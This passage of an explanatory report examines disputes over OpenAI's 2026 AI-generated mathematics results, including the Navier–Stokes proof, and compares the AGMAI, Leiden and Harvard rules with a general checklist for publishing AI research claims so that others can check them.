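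The two approaches work better together. A claimant can run several model reviewers before publishing, answer each objection, and release the objections with the answers. This leaves false alarms to the claimant, who knows the work best and can dismiss them fastest. Experts can start with the objections that the claimant answered badly. They should also check a few randomly chosen claims that drew no objections, because otherwise nobody will find out what the models miss.

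## Publishing a claim so that others can check it

Several of the disputes described so far were about facts that the claimant already knew, such as how many problems a system had tried or who had chosen them. A claimant can easily record such facts during the work, but outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them later. In 2026, mathematicians wrote several sets of rules for publishing these facts, two of them after a series of announcements by OpenAI.

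### OpenAI's September announcements

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In their solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Another OpenAI model took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and the company published it on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave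 mathematicians confidence in the result.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of contacting OpenAI. He asked when it had sent its first prompt, and waited some time for a direct answer. It turned out that OpenAI had started only a few days earlier, after hearing about the pair's work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but he says it did not answer the question about training.

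OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. It also offered to show the pair its prompts. Publishing dated prompts with the proof would have settled the question of timing for everyone on the first day, but not whether the pair's data had helped train the models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

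On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company released its large collection of papers 15 days later. Until then, mathematicians had very little to check, and a doctoral student working on an open problem had no easy way to tell whether the model had already solved it.

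### Solved problems as a proxy

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

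This is another example of the danger of over-optimizing a proxy, in this case the number of solved problems. People usually had to understand something new to solve a famous problem, so solutions were a fairly good sign of progress. An AI system can now produce a correct proof that nobody understands, and a company competing to solve the most problems has little reason to explain its solutions. The medallists also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write up proofs properly or cite the earlier work behind them.

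People can still come to understand a proof that AI produced. A mathematician published an explicit version of OpenAI's matrix multiplication method within three weeks of its release. But that was one of the most celebrated results in the collection, and many of the others may never get such a careful reader. The medallists point out that supervisors also choose problems to develop their students' skills. A student can still work on a problem that AI has solved, but will probably get less credit for it.

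### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members take no payment from AI companies and have no power over the companies' decisions. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) reports that the group announced itself on the same day OpenAI announced its 100 solved problems.

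In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged that companies could ignore the group or use it for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to explain how to do better. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them the usual standards if they had been interested.

The group received more than 600 replies to a survey and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models that other scientists can't use. The rest is for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians normally do. If nobody understands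 it yet, the company should:

1. Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced the ideas in the proof, even if the model found those ideas independently.
2. Have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a readable introduction and precise statements.
3. Deposit the paper promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of changes.
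4. Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
5. Formalize the proof as far as possible, include a reference file with the intended statement, and make clear which parts a computer has checked.
6. Explain how it came to use AI on the problem. For a large release, it should also explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.
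7. Help to pay for the work of understanding the results.

Under the last recommendation, existing non-profit organisations would decide who gets the money. This is a sensible safeguard, because a company that chose which mathematicians to fund could favour those friendly to it.

The costs are probably modest for a large AI company. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in OpenAI's October release took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each of the 4,000 or so attempts took about that much, they cost $0.4 million to $4 million in total. If a mathematician needs two weeks to understand one result, at $2,000 a week, understanding all 372 groups of results would cost about $1.5 million. Without outside funding, universities would have to pay for most of that work, or it wouldn't happen.

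### How OpenAI's October release compared

OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice for its release of 6 October.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing on private models | Used an unreleased model and defended further testing of such models | No |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases | In part, at best |
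| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public revision log | In part |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Left the model unnamed, gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and gave an average computing figure | In part |
| Formalize the proofs | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% | In part |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems | Yes for the total |
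| Pay for human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |

The biggest gap is in the record of method, where ten reasoning summaries cover less than 3% of the 372 groups. The format wasn't new to OpenAI, which in August had published walkthroughs of the model's reasoning with a much smaller release, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

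An average computing figure is also a poor guide to how much computing the most interesting results took. Leech and colleagues note that the proof about the zeros of the zeta function did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and infer that it took far more computing than the average. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that the Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars. A university could afford to repeat a $500 run but not one that cost millions.

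OpenAI's attempt count is more useful, but readers also need to know how the company chose the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, compared with about 9% in October. The model is unlikely to have become much worse, but the October problems may have been harder, or OpenAI may have counted successes differently.

OpenAI ignored the advisory group's central request, as the Association for Human Mathematics said (AHM, 2026). But it also published an attempt count, many Lean proofs and a revision log, which helped outsiders check its work, so the association's accusation of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" is overstated.

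OpenAI's defence is that it has to keep evaluating internal models to develop tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this one responsibly. That is a good reason to test a model's mathematics before release, but the tests don't have to use famous open problems. Mathematicians could supply problems they have solved but not published. Such problems are scarce, though, and a strong model might solve nearly all of them, in which case they would no longer measure its limits. A reasonable compromise would be to test on open problems but give outside mathematicians access to the same model at the same time. This would also answer much of the group's complaint about private models.

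### Responsibility, credit and formal proof

Two other groups of mathematicians wrote rules in 2026. About 60 researchers met in Leiden, the Netherlands, in September 2025, and 16 people then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It was published on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and set out their conclusions in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

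| | Leiden Declaration | AGMAI | Harvard summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Human authors alone answer for correctness and citations | The company must make sure that human understanding follows | Authors answer for their claims, whatever Lean or an AI reviewer has checked |
| Credit | Goes to people, never to AI systems | Company must cite the papers where the ideas first appeared | Less emphasis on the first proof, more on explanation and other work |
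| Formal proof | Where feasible and appropriate | As far as possible | As a supplement to existing practice, with experts guiding shared libraries |

The rules differ most over a proof that nobody understands yet. Under the Leiden Declaration, human authors would have to take responsibility for an argument they can't follow. AGMAI would let a company publish the proof and help pay for people to understand it afterwards. AGMAI's approach seems better when Lean has checked the proof and a person has checked the statement, since withholding a correct result has little benefit. The Leiden rule is better for an unformalized proof, because nobody knows whether it is right and readers need someone to take responsibility for it.

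Harvard CMSA proposes the larger change to how mathematicians receive credit. Departments have long judged them mainly by the theorems they prove first. The Harvard participants want to move away from this, especially where an AI tool could produce the argument with little work. They would give credit for turning an AI proof into readable mathematics, and for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI results. Someone who had spent three years on a problem would then lose less if a model solved it first. Hiring committees would find this harder to apply, because judging the quality of an explanation takes more expertise and time than counting theorems.

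The disagreement over formal proof is mostly about who does the work. OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes proof in only 17 hours, so it is reasonable to expect an AI company to formalize most of what it publishes. The Leiden recommendation is for individual mathematicians, who may lack the tools and training.

The Leiden group also warned against announcing results in press releases or blog posts without a paper. OpenAI announced its 100 solved problems this way three months later.

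### A checklist for any field

Most of these rules would also work outside mathematics. The table combines them with lessons from the disputes in earlier sections.

| Item | What to publish | Dispute it would have shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | What the system found, under what conditions, and what remains unknown | Whether AlphaChip's success covered Google's own chips or chips in general |
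| Evidence level | The strongest check the result has passed, and who ran it | Whether the A-Lab had made new compounds |
| Attempt count | Everything the system tried, and how people chose it | How impressive OpenAI's 100 solved problems were |
| Prompts and logs | Dated prompts, any material supplied, and a summary of the reasoning | When OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes and what it had been told |
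| Human contributions | Who did each stage of the work | How autonomous Claude's enzyme search was |
| Prior-art search | Where people looked, under which names, and whom they asked | Whether GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems |
| Data and code | Inputs, scoring programs and results, including failures | Whether AlphaChip beat older methods |
| Conflicts of interest | Employers, investments and competing products | The argument over Markov's undisclosed role in Google's unpublished study |
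| Correction log | Every change, with its date and reason | Why counts of Aletheia's new solutions differ |

The first three items can fit into two sentences. The full claim behind the headline "AI designs new arthritis drug" might be "Of 300 proteins that the system designed, 24 bound to the target in one laboratory, at concentrations of up to 1,000 nanomolar. Nobody has yet tested their effect on cells or patients." A reader can see from this that the result is a set of candidates, and roughly how selective the team had to be.

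Some items would have helped much more than others. A proper prior-art search would have prevented the Erdős claim. Stating the evidence level would have helped less with the A-Lab, because its team believed its software had identified the compounds correctly.

Releasing data and code may save the most time. Outsiders could run Sakana AI's GPU programs, and they found the error in its speed claims within about a day. But the argument over AlphaChip, whose original chip blocks remain secret, has lasted more than four years. Chips are harder to evaluate than short programs, so the missing data explains only part of the difference.

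Readers also need some assurance that nobody altered the records after a dispute began. A claimant can provide it with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long log from its hash. A company could therefore publish the hash of its log when it announces a result and release the log itself months later. Anyone could then recalculate the hash to check that the log hadn't changed. Researchers could protect their own drafts in the same way before putting them into an AI system. A published hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date, so it can't show that the log was complete or accurate.

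### Objections to disclosure

Some results are dangerous to publish in full. A faster method for factoring large numbers could break widely used encryption, and the logs of a biology project could help someone make a toxin. A company should be able to delay or withhold such material. The committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof accepted this when it recommended a short, fixed delay. But the danger of some results is a poor reason to withhold the prompts for hundreds of results in pure mathematics. Even for a dangerous result, a company can usually publish the number of attempts, the conflicts of interest and a general description of the evidence.

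Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some of the items. Competitors could use full records of a strong model's reasoning to train their own models, which is probably one reason companies prefer to release summaries. AGMAI asks only for a summary. Trade secrets are most likely to be in the logs, data and code. A company can show these in confidence to an outside examiner, who answers questions both sides have agreed on. For Navier–Stokes, one question could be whether any prompt described Buckmaster and Alpöge's method. The public would have to trust the examiner, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge its own claim. The other items reveal little about how a company builds its models. A low success rate may embarrass the company, but readers' need to know it matters more.

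Disclosure can also delay useful results, but the checklist doesn't require anyone to wait for peer review. A claimant can publish immediately, mark an item "not done yet" and fill it in later. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal for more than a year. If every claim had to wait that long, the delay could do serious harm, particularly in medicine. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden group, complained that companies keep key details private, as Sloman reported in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026). The risk of delay doesn't justify announcing results before their papers, since nobody can use a proof they haven't seen.

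Outsiders can often check whether a claim is correct without access to the model, as the outside rerun of the Lean check on OpenAI's zeta function proof showed. But someone could read all of OpenAI's October manuscripts without learning how many other problems the model had failed to solve, and a mathematician needs to know that when deciding whether to try the model on another problem.
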